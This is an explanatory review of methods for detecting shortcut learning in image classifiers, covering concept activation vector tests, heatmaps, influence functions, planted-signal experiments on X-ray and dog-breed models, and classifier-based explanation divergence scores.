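# Detecting model shortcuts that no predefined concept set names

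## What a shortcut is and how a concept test works

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data and drives the model's output, but has no proper connection to the task. One way to look for shortcuts is a concept test, in which a person names a feature, supplies examples of it, and measures how strongly the model's output depends on it. The test covers only features that somebody thought to name. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this matters. An engineer who builds models to detect arthritis in knee X-rays receives a finished one, a ResNet-50 (a common type of image-recognition network), which a hospital is about to use. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag that appears in the images.

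Checking the model's accuracy would probably not help her. Developers normally split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so a tag that predicts arthritis in one predicts it in the other. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show the problem with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons always in the other two. At least three rules solve this task and do equally well on a test set with the same layout: going by shape, counting the white pixels (moons are smaller), or going by location. The network had learned location, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance fell to random guessing. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real pneumonia classifier that did well on scans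 from the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan, and a hospital's pneumonia rate helps predict whether a patient there has pneumonia. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that the same correlations are usually present in validation data, which developers use to choose between candidate models, so model selection doesn't remove the shortcut either.

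*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal definition. A correlation is spurious if it links the target to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Some spurious correlations come from the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water), while others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

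Adebayo and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to decide which features count as relevant. The decision is easy for a hospital tag but harder for something like a patient's age, which changes the risk of many diseases and so may deserve some weight. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) count the use of such an attribute as a shortcut when it affects the model's fairness across groups of patients without considerably improving its performance.

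### Encoding and reliance

A model encodes a feature if the feature can be read from the model's internal state. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the feature from the activations, which are the numbers a layer computes for each input. A model relies on a feature if changing the feature changes the model's output for the task. People often take encoding as evidence of reliance, but it is weak evidence.

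Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses the information that a probe can read from its activations. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the direction it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Their probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always giving the more common answer, but erasing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Fine-grained parts of speech were about as easy to read out (89.5%), but erasing them cut word prediction from 94% to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%, so much of the damage came from losing that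 specific information. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much BERT relied on the property, though six is a small sample. Elazar and colleagues also acknowledge that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage than the one where they intervened.

Medical models behave the same way. Brown and colleagues trained chest X-ray models to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs), then checked how well a new output layer could estimate the patient's age from each model's internal features. They compared models with similar average errors in estimating age, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The difference in performance per decade of patient age was 1.6% for models trained on data balanced for age and 47% for models trained on data where age and disease were correlated. Measuring only how well the models encoded age would not have distinguished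 the two groups.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain how this can happen. The last layer of a network assigns weights to the features that the earlier layers produce. Two tasks can use the same features with different weights, so a new last layer can learn to predict race from a disease model's features even if the original last layer combines them in a way that makes race irrelevant. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the distinction between information a network contains and information it uses one of their five principles for research on the insides of neural networks. They point to a parallel in the human visual system, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad areas, but only some of those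 signals predict how people categorise the object. They recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether the behaviour changes.

### Testing with Concept Activation Vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the concept test that Adebayo and colleagues later chose to represent the whole class. A concept is a feature that a person can describe in words and illustrate with examples, such as "striped" or "hospital tag". The examples define the concept. They need not come from the training data, and the model need never have had a label for the concept. For some concepts, 30 pictures from an image search were enough, but medical concepts took more work. When Adebayo and colleagues tested a model that estimates bone age from hand X-rays, a certified radiologist annotated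 325 images for each concept. The concepts were the finger joints, the wrist and the other places where a radiologist looks. The concept set is the list of such concepts, chosen before the audit begins.

The procedure starts with two sets of images, one showing the concept (say, striped things) and one of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer $l$. If the layer has $m$ neurons, each image becomes a point in $m$-dimensional space. The analyst then fits a linear classifier that separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. So far the method is a probe, which measures only whether the layer encodes the concept.

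The next step moves on to reliance. Take an image $x$ of the class under study, for instance a zebra, and let $f_l(x)$ be its activations at the layer. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that the rest of the network computes, from those activations to the score for class $k$. The analyst works out how that score changes when the activations move a tiny distance in the direction of the concept:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

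This is a directional derivative. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the concept vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the gradient of the zebra score at one image is (0.4, −0.1, 0.2), the derivative is 0.24 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.40, so a little more stripiness raises the zebra score. At another image the gradient might be (−0.5, 0.3, 0.1), which gives −0.22, so a little more stripiness lowers the score.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which the derivative is positive:

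$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\right]$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of images in the class, and the bracketed term is 1 for an image with a positive derivative and 0 otherwise.

If the derivative is positive for 92 of 100 zebra images, the score for "stripes" is 0.92. The score counts only the sign of each derivative, so derivatives of 0.40 and 0.0004 contribute equally. It therefore measures how consistently stripes push the prediction towards "zebra", but not how strongly. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that includes the size of the derivatives.

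Any two sets of images will produce a concept vector, even two sets of random photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, using a different batch of random images each time, and compute a score from every run. A direction unrelated to zebras should raise the zebra score about as often as it lowers it, so its scores should average about 0.5. A two-sided t-test checks whether the average differs from 0.5, and the analyst discards any concept that fails. A concept whose scores are reliably below 0.5 also passes, but it counts against the class. In their own experiments, the test eliminated the concept "dotted", which had a high score for zebras at one layer of an image classifier.

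There is decent evidence that the method works for features somebody has named. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption matched the picture. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to get an approximate ground truth about which ones depended on the captions. The TCAV scores followed it closely in the two classes they report, cabs and cucumbers. The caption is a good example of a shortcut, but the researchers had put it there themselves and made a caption concept to test for it.

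Suppose that the zebra photographs also carry a photographer's tag in one corner, that the network depends on the tag, and that the analyst's list consists of stripes, dots and zigzags. She gets a score for each of these three concepts, the highest being a reasonable-looking 0.92 for stripes, but none for the tag. She cannot infer the tag's score from the others, because the scores are not shares of a total. Even with stripes at 0.92, the tag could have scored 1.00 if she had tested it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a bar chart of concept scores looks like one result although every bar is a separate test. When they planted a tag and left it off the list, the scores of the listed concepts did not reveal it.

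Even the biases that TCAV has found fit this pattern. Kim and colleagues report that in widely used image classifiers the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and that a race concept was tied to "ping-pong ball". They say these results confirmed a suspicion, and earlier work had already reported the ping-pong case. They also accept that no interpretation of this kind will cover every human concept.

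### Heatmaps and bottlenecks

The engineer can also use feature attribution, which gives every pixel (or word) of an input a score for its part in the prediction. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap. The simplest version takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Nobody has to name a concept first, but a person still has to look at the map and recognise what it highlights. To find the tag, she must be looking at an image that contains it and at the map for the class it predicts. Even with the right images, people read these maps poorly. In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues showed heatmaps to 50 online workers and asked how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the network. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

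A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts from the image, then predicts the label from those concepts, so a doctor can inspect the intermediate values and correct any that are wrong. In a standard example, which Sinha and Zhang (2025) reproduce in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, the model grades a knee X-ray using features such as joint space and bony growths on the femur. These concepts also come from a list drawn up beforehand. Experts chose it in the original design, and a language model proposes it in some later versions. A tag missing from the list may still affect the label, even though everything has to pass through the listed concepts. The main reason is what Sinha and Zhang call concept leakage, in which the values meant to represent the concepts also pick up other information from the image.

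### Three ways for a feature to stay off the list

A concept set can omit a feature because nobody anticipated it, even if the feature is easy to see and name. The hospital tag on an X-ray is an example. Once somebody suspects it, a TCAV run takes little more than a pile of X-rays with tags, so the hard part is thinking to test it. In *Position*, a paper about finding unknown concepts in models and data, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) call a concept unknown when the researcher cannot specify beforehand that it answers the question, though it may be familiar once found. In their example, a researcher knows what surprise is but had not known that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

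Other features are imperceptible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues found that neural networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which nobody had known was possible. Glocker and colleagues note that expert radiologists appear unable to do this, or at least are not trained to. An engineer can still run a concept test for race by using hospital records to sort the X-rays, but she cannot notice the signal by looking at the image or a heatmap. If there are no records of a feature, she cannot assemble the examples she needs to start the test.

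The third obstacle is that people may be able to see a feature but have no words for it. Some networks learn their own concepts from the task without any concept labels, and Sinha and Zhang observe that users have to work out for themselves what these concepts mean. Suppose such a network, trained on knee X-rays, produced a concept whose strongest examples all shared a certain faint graininess near the joint. A radiologist might agree that the images look alike but have no term for what they share, and so no way to tell whether it is part of the disease or something the scanner produced. Peng and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from finding the feature.

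## A planted tag, stripes and blur, hidden from the tester

Researchers can score an explanation tool only if they know what it should have found, and they don't know this when nobody has noticed the shortcut. One way round this is to plant a shortcut in a model and check whether the tool, or a person using it, finds it. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study did this and, unlike earlier studies, included the case where the tester doesn't know what to look for.

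### Earlier tests, where the tester knew

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty skies and empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tried put weight on the background.

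They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a model. Across three heatmap methods, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, and 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most participants noticed that the first model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected models with other faults much more firmly, because those models' predictions were wrong. A model with a shortcut usually gets the answer right, so its predictions don't reveal the shortcut.

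Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a flaw in the bird and dog experiment. A model trained on those images can reach high accuracy using only the animal, only the background, or both. A heatmap that marks only the animal may therefore be accurate, so it can't be counted as wrong for missing the background.

In one study, researchers gave each bird photograph a random label, so nothing in the original picture could predict it. They then altered the pictures in one class by blurring a region, changing its brightness or hue, adding noise, or adding a watermark. Any model that does reliably better than chance on such data must be using the alteration. They trained 100 models, and 70 of them reached over 95% accuracy. For those models, a heatmap of how much each part of the image contributes to the prediction should put nearly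 all its weight on the altered region. When the region covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP, put 69% of its weight there on average, compared with the 40% expected from random weights. No method was reliable for the fainter alterations, which are the ones a person is most likely to need help finding.

In both studies the researchers knew which region to check. An engineer who receives a finished model doesn't.

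### Models with a known defect

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small network and a ResNet-50 on each of three image tasks. The first task was to sort hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, from infancy to after puberty, using 12,282 training images. The second was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a five-step scale, and the third was to recognise ten breeds of dog.

They planted one of three signals in the training images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Each signal appeared in one class only. In the bone age task, for example, they pasted the tag onto every pre-puberty X-ray. They call the blur "non-visible", but a person who knew about it could probably see it, so "hard to notice" is more accurate.

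Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that the model uses it, so the researchers measured reliance directly. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for image $x$, let $c$ be the signal, and let $\text{SCF}(x, c)$ be the same image with the signal added. The spurious score for a class $j$ is

$$SC_{c,j}(f) = P\left[\, f(\text{SCF}(x, c)) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j \,\right]$$

The score is the fraction of clean images outside the predicted class that the model moves into the class when the signal is added. Suppose a model assigns 150 of 200 clean X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty. After the researchers paste the tag onto all 150, the model calls 138 of them pre-puberty, so its score is 138/150, or 0.92.

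The researchers called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They excluded models in between, so the two groups differ more clearly than they would in a hospital, where a model may rely on a tag only some of the time.

The score settles part of Zhou and colleagues' objection by showing that the tag can override everything else in the image. It doesn't show that the model ignores the bones when a pre-puberty X-ray carries a tag, because the bones and the tag then indicate the same answer.

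### Three measures

The researchers could then compare explanations from a model that relied on the tag with explanations from one that didn't. They defined three measures, plus a variant of the last, each scoring the similarity between two explanations.

| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model, image with the signal | Ideal map that marks only the signal | The method finds the signal |
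| Cause for concern | Spurious model, image without the signal | Normal model, image without the signal | The engineer gets no warning |
| False alarm | Normal model, image with the signal | Spurious model, image with the signal | A sound model looks defective |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal model, image with the signal | Ideal map that marks only the signal | A sound model looks defective |

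The cause-for-concern measure stands for the engineer's situation. She doesn't know about the tag and happens to be looking at X-rays that lack it.

For heatmaps, the researchers measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Two images of random noise score below 0.00023, and two unrelated natural images score below 0.005.

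### What the heatmaps showed

The study tested four attribution methods. Gradient is the plain pixel gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop alters the backward pass through the network so that only positive signals get through. These are the scores for the bone age model and the tag:

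| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row shows that the heatmap can help an engineer who already suspects the tag. If she picks an X-ray with a tag and asks for the pre-puberty heatmap, the map mostly marks the tag. Scores were somewhat higher for the dog model (0.71 to 0.88) and lower for the knee model (0.47 to 0.76).

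The false alarm rows weaken that result. Heatmaps for a normal model, which the tag barely affects, still resembled the ideal map for a tag-dependent model, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. For the dog model, the scores were 0.73 to 0.81. An engineer therefore can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the model uses it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had already compared pairs of models and pairs of inputs and found that some attribution methods are more likely than others to give weight to features that don't matter to the model.

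Guided Backprop has the best score for known-signal detection and the worst for nearly everything else, possibly because it depends little on a network's upper layers. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the upper layers of a trained network with random weights, and the Guided Backprop heatmaps hardly changed. The method would therefore tend to highlight whatever stands out in the picture, including a tag, whether or not the model uses it.

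### Does a weak similarity count as no warning?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heatmaps do not reveal a tag or stripes to someone who doesn't know about them. A low score means that the tag-dependent model and the normal model produce visibly different heatmaps even when the picture has no tag, so a high score is the bad result. Guided Backprop's scores fit the conclusion, since they run from 0.64 to 0.75 across the three tasks. The other three methods' scores don't fit it, because they fall between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or slightly above it on the researchers' own scale.

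For the same three methods, the blur's cause-for-concern scores are mostly even lower than the tag's, from 0.22 to 0.38. If low scores were a warning, the blur would be easier to suspect than the tag, which is implausible.

The researchers also note that false alarm scores are typically higher than cause-for-concern scores, and infer that the methods are better at raising false alarms than at exposing a defective model. This inference is hard to follow, because a lower cause-for-concern score is supposed to be better.

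The study gives no baseline similarity score for a pair of normal models, though it trained five models for each condition and could have computed one. Two networks trained on the same clean images from different random starting points may also produce different heatmaps. A score of 0.37 would give no information about the tag if two normal models also scored about 0.37 against each other, but it would give a lot if they scored 0.8. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) pursues that possibility by comparing explanations from spurious and non-spurious models.

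Even then the engineer couldn't see the difference, because she has only one model. She would need a normal model to compare it with, and if she had one she could deploy that instead. So the conclusion is probably right about her, but the similarity scores are weak evidence for it. The study's results with human participants are better evidence.

Two tables in the same appendix also seem to conflict on the blur. In the table covering all three tasks, known-signal detection for the blur is poor, at 0.13 to 0.21 for bone age and no higher than 0.35 on any task. The other table gives the similarity between the bone age blur model's heatmaps and the ground truth as 0.49 to 0.92. The scores are labeled slightly differently but appear to be the same quantity, and the matching tables for the tag roughly agree. The claim that heatmaps miss the blur therefore rests on only one of the two tables, although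 the results of Zhou and colleagues on faint alterations agree with it.

### Testing by name

The 2020 study had tried TCAV on the bird and dog model, with the background as the concept, and reported promising results. For the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues gave the bone age models six anatomical concepts, which were three rows of finger joints, the wrist, and the two bones of the forearm. For the dog models, they used ear shape, head type and coat colour, and paid online workers to label the breeds. They fitted each concept vector 100 times.

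The researchers compared a spurious model with a normal one by running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the concept rankings. The test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers, then calculates the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. They counted the difference as significant if that probability was below 5%.

When the researchers included the tag or the stripes in the list of concepts, the test found a significant difference. The normal models showed no reliance on the planted signals, so TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did. When the researchers left the planted signal off the list and compared only the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference for the tag, the stripes or the blur. A concept test of this kind can confirm a shortcut that somebody already suspects and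 has named, but it gave the researchers no reason to suspect one that was missing from the list.

This is unsurprising, because a TCAV score does not measure how strongly a concept affects the prediction. Suppose a model learns to rely mainly on the tag for pre-puberty X-rays, and the wrist now matters a tenth as much as before. If the wrist still pushes the prediction in the same direction on the same images, its score does not change. The model also has to tell the other four stages apart, and none of them carries a tag, so training still rewards learning anatomy.

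The blur is the more worrying result because TCAV missed it even when the researchers tested for it by name. The blur model's spurious score was above 0.85, so it certainly used the blur, and an engineer who had guessed and tested the right concept would have been wrongly reassured. TCAV looks for a single direction in the activations, and a blurred background may not correspond to one, but the study doesn't settle the cause.

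The researchers also looked at ACE, an existing method that cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so nobody has to write a list of them. ACE can find a planted signal only if the segmentation isolates it. The segmentation isolated the tag in 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Why a null result is not proof of sameness

The researchers found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models on ordinary concepts, and concluded that the models show "high similarity" on them. That is a stronger claim than the test supports. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. Unsurprising data may mean that there is no difference, or that the test was too weak to detect one.

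Such a test can miss a large change when it compares only a few values. Suppose, for illustration, that the comparison used one score per concept, so six from each model, and that four of the six concepts in the spurious model scored lower than every concept in the normal model. The gap between the two cumulative distributions would be 4/6, and the test would give a p-value of about 0.14, which isn't significant. With six values on each side, the gap must be at least 5/6 to be significant at the 5% level. With 100 values on each side, a gap of about 0.2 is enough.

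To show that the two models are alike, the researchers would have needed an equivalence test, which means deciding beforehand how large a difference matters and then showing that the real difference is very likely smaller. The kind of test they used did find a difference when the tag or the stripes were on the list, so it could detect large differences, but smaller ones can't be ruled out.

The practical conclusion doesn't require the scores to be identical. Even a significant difference would help the engineer little, because she would have no normal model for comparison and would have to recognise a shift in the scores for wrists and finger joints as a sign of a hospital tag.

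### Ranking the training images

The third kind of explanation in the study uses an influence function, which estimates how much each training image affected the model's error on a given test image. The engineer looks at the most influential training images. If she picks a test X-ray with a tag and those images all have tags too, she has found the shortcut. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation for a large network, so the researchers trained a linear model to imitate the network and ranked the images by their influence on that model instead. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

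When the signal was known, the method worked, in that spurious models drew more of their top-ranked images from those with the signal. But Adebayo and colleagues noticed that a common check on such rankings can mislead. The check counts how many of the top images belong to the same class as the test image, on the assumption that a good model learns about pre-puberty hands from other pre-puberty hands. A model that relies on the tag also does well, because the tagged training images are all pre-puberty. The spurious models scored higher on the check, so an engineer who used it would have trusted the defective model more.

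### Two hundred users

Similarity scores can't show how people would use an explanation, so the researchers ran an experiment with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend deploying the dog breed classifier, whose task is one where an ordinary person knows roughly what should matter.

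The researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not tell the others. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training images, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk marking statistically significant results.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
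|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group of participants who knew nothing about spurious signals rejected the spurious model. Among those the researchers had warned, only the TCAV users rejected it, with a median of 2. People who saw only predictions gave it a 4 whether or not they had been warned. This is the study's most direct evidence on the engineer's problem, and it is unfavorable to her.

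The differences are small, though, and some go in the opposite direction. Uninformed participants still rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal model when they had SmoothGrad or TCAV, while those with predictions alone rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the spurious model. Informed TCAV users' ratings also dropped by one point, from 3 to 2, and their advantage is that 2 falls below the middle of the scale.

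Where to draw the line between uncertainty and rejection is also a judgement. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues described medians of 2, 2 and 3 for a spurious model as a sign that users were uncertain, but in the 2022 study a median of 2 counts as rejection. The later study's larger sample and control group may justify the firmer reading.

### Limits and later work

Adebayo and colleagues list several limits. They tested only image models, and they can't say whether the findings carry over to other kinds of data, such as time series. They covered three families of explanation, and others exist. They also acknowledge that their "normal" models may rely on spurious signals that nobody planted, since they had ruled out only the three on their own list. (The researchers checked their own models with a finite set of tests, and were careful about what that entitled them to claim.)

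The planted signals were also easier targets than many real shortcuts. Each was tied to one class and confined to a known part of the image, and the models in the comparison relied on them heavily. Tools that miss these signals will probably do no better on weak, diffuse shortcuts, which even the successful tools might miss.

Later researchers have continued to plant shortcuts to compare explanation methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses a model with a known spurious correlation, based on earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, to check whether its tests of explanation methods pick out the one that best exposes the correlation. This helps an engineer choose a tool, but the researchers knew the signal in advance. Finding shortcuts that are not known in advance had not become much easier by the end of 2024. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*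 describes finding shortcuts with standard explanation software as still challenging, particularly complex ones, and the methods it surveys mostly help a domain expert organise and inspect explanations.

Other groups have moved away from explanations of single predictions. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) note that most detection methods look for patterns in the data or in a model's mistakes. If every pre-puberty X-ray has a tag and no other X-ray does, the model makes no mistakes that could expose the tag. They look instead at how training on a new task shifts the representations of a model already trained on other data. They report concepts that cut accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, by up to 95%, and shortcuts in clinical notes that led to dangerous false negatives.

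*UNMASK* (2026) applies a two-step procedure to text classifiers. The first step searches the training data for attributes, including ones nobody has recorded, that appear with a label more or less often than they should. A model may use only some of these, so the second step tests which ones its predictions causally depend on. Adebayo and colleagues had relied on the engineer to think of possible shortcuts, which the first step now searches for. The second step resembles their spurious score.

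## Signals in explanations that a trained detector finds and people miss

Adebayo and colleagues' similarity scores could not separate the effect of a planted tag from that of the networks' random starting points. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* compares explanations from many shortcut models and many clean ones. The EDS researchers trained a classifier to predict, from a single explanation, which kind of model it came from. If the classifier predicts well on models outside its training data, the explanations differ between the two groups in some way, whether or not a person could see it.

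### What the score measures

Let $x$ be an explanation and $Y$ its label, 1 for a shortcut model and 0 for a clean one, with equal numbers of each. Let $X_1$ and $X_0$ be the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The classifier $f$ gives a probability for each label, and its loss $\ell$, measured in bits, is high when it gives the correct label a low probability. The researchers show that the loss has three parts:

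$$\ell(f) = 1 - D_{JS}(X_0, X_1) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}(Y|x \,\|\, f(x))\right]$$

The 1 is the uncertainty about the label without an explanation, which is the same as for a fair coin toss. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is the average share of that uncertainty that one explanation removes. It is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations, and 1 if they never produce the same explanation. The last term penalizes a classifier for wrong probabilities. It is close to 0 for a very good classifier, so the loss is then about $1 - D_{JS}$.

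Suppose 80% of heatmaps from shortcut models and 20% from clean models highlight the top left corner, and nothing else distinguishes them. The best classifier uses the corner and is right 80% of the time. The divergence is 0.28 bits, so a single heatmap removes only a little over a quarter of the uncertainty about which kind of model produced it.

In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for the last term to vanish, and the loss was hard to estimate. The researchers therefore define the Explainer Divergence Score as the classifier's accuracy on explanations from unseen models, where 0.5 is chance. They argue that different kinds of explanation can then be compared directly, since every score is an accuracy. That is mostly right, but the score also depends on how well the classifier learns. A low score may mean that the explanation carries little information or that the classifier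 failed to extract it.

### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the score on artificial explanations. The task was to tell hearts from ovals, with a vertical stripe planted in one class. An ideal heatmap, which marks the stripe (or the place where it would be) for shortcut models and the shape for clean ones, scored 0.82. The same heatmap with added noise scored 0.70, and pure noise scored 0.51. Adebayo and colleagues' known-signal detection measure barely distinguished pure noise from the ideal heatmap, giving them 0.97 and 1.00.

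That comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of the older measure. Two images of random noise had a structural similarity of almost 0 in the hidden-tag study, while two sets of noise heatmaps scored 0.996 here, so the two teams must have computed the index differently. One possible cause, though this is only a guess, is a wrong setting for the range of pixel values, which can make almost any two images score as similar.

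The other two experiments used real explanations from networks that classify shapes in reduced versions of two image collections: dSprites, which contains simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, which contains three-dimensional ones. The researchers planted a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole image in one arbitrarily chosen class. For each signal, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones from different starting points. They trained the classifier on 70 of each and tested it on the remaining 30, using images not used in its training.

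They tested one method from each of three families. Integrated Gradients produces heatmaps. TraceInCP ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, using gradients from stages of training. Concept Model Extraction (CME) predicts the values of a set of concepts from a network's activations. In the table, "unrelated" means images that lack the planted signal and belong to a class that never had it.

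| Images and signal | Heatmap, all | Heatmap, unrelated | Influence, all | Influence, unrelated | Concepts, all | Concepts, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
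| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could tell almost every time whether the model relied on the signal, even from the heatmap of an image without the signal in a class that never had it. Influential training images did better than heatmaps on dSprites and worse on 3dshapes, so the results don't show which method is better in general. Concept extraction was usually the weakest. The researchers describe every score as significantly above chance, but the lowest was 0.53, with a margin of error of up to 0.04, for concepts on 3dshapes images of the affected class without the square.

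The older measures' nine values for influential images are the same to three decimal places on both image collections. This looks like a copying error, and it affects the comparison with those measures.

### Two opposite headlines

The paper's subtitle, "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations", is a direct reply to a paper by Adebayo and colleagues whose title uses "Ineffective". Both conclusions can be true because the studies tested different things. The hidden-tag study tested whether a person who sees a few explanations from one model, and doesn't know what to look for, will reject it. The classifier experiments tested whether explanations from shortcut models differ systematically from those of clean models. People can miss even a consistent difference if they have never seen the two groups side by side.

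There is less evidence that people can't see the difference than that it exists. The researchers saw no obvious signal in the 3dshapes heatmaps and inferred that other people would miss it too, but these experiments had no human participants. The hidden-tag study did have participants, who mostly failed to reject the shortcut model, but they saw different explanations of different models. They also had no practice, whereas the classifier had learned from labelled explanations of 140 models. A fairer comparison would give people the same labelled examples first, since they may miss the signal partly because they lack training.

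It's also unclear what the classifier recognises. A network that can identify one class by a stripe may learn less about that class's shape, which could change how it handles every other image. The classifier would then be detecting a real consequence of the shortcut. But any consistent difference in training data, even a harmless one, might leave similar traces. The researchers could have tested this by training a third group of models on data with some harmless change and checking whether the classifier flagged those too. Without such a group, we can conclude from a score of 1.00 that the two training recipes leave distinguishable traces, but the shortcut is only the most likely reason.

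### An auditor with one model

The engineer with the knee X-ray model can't use this method as it stands, because the classifier needs reference models whose shortcut status is already known, and she has one model of unknown status. If she had the hospital's data and training recipe, she could train reference models herself, but she would need 200 networks for each signal. As with a predefined concept set, she would also have to choose in advance which signal to plant, and if she doesn't suspect the tag, she will plant something else.

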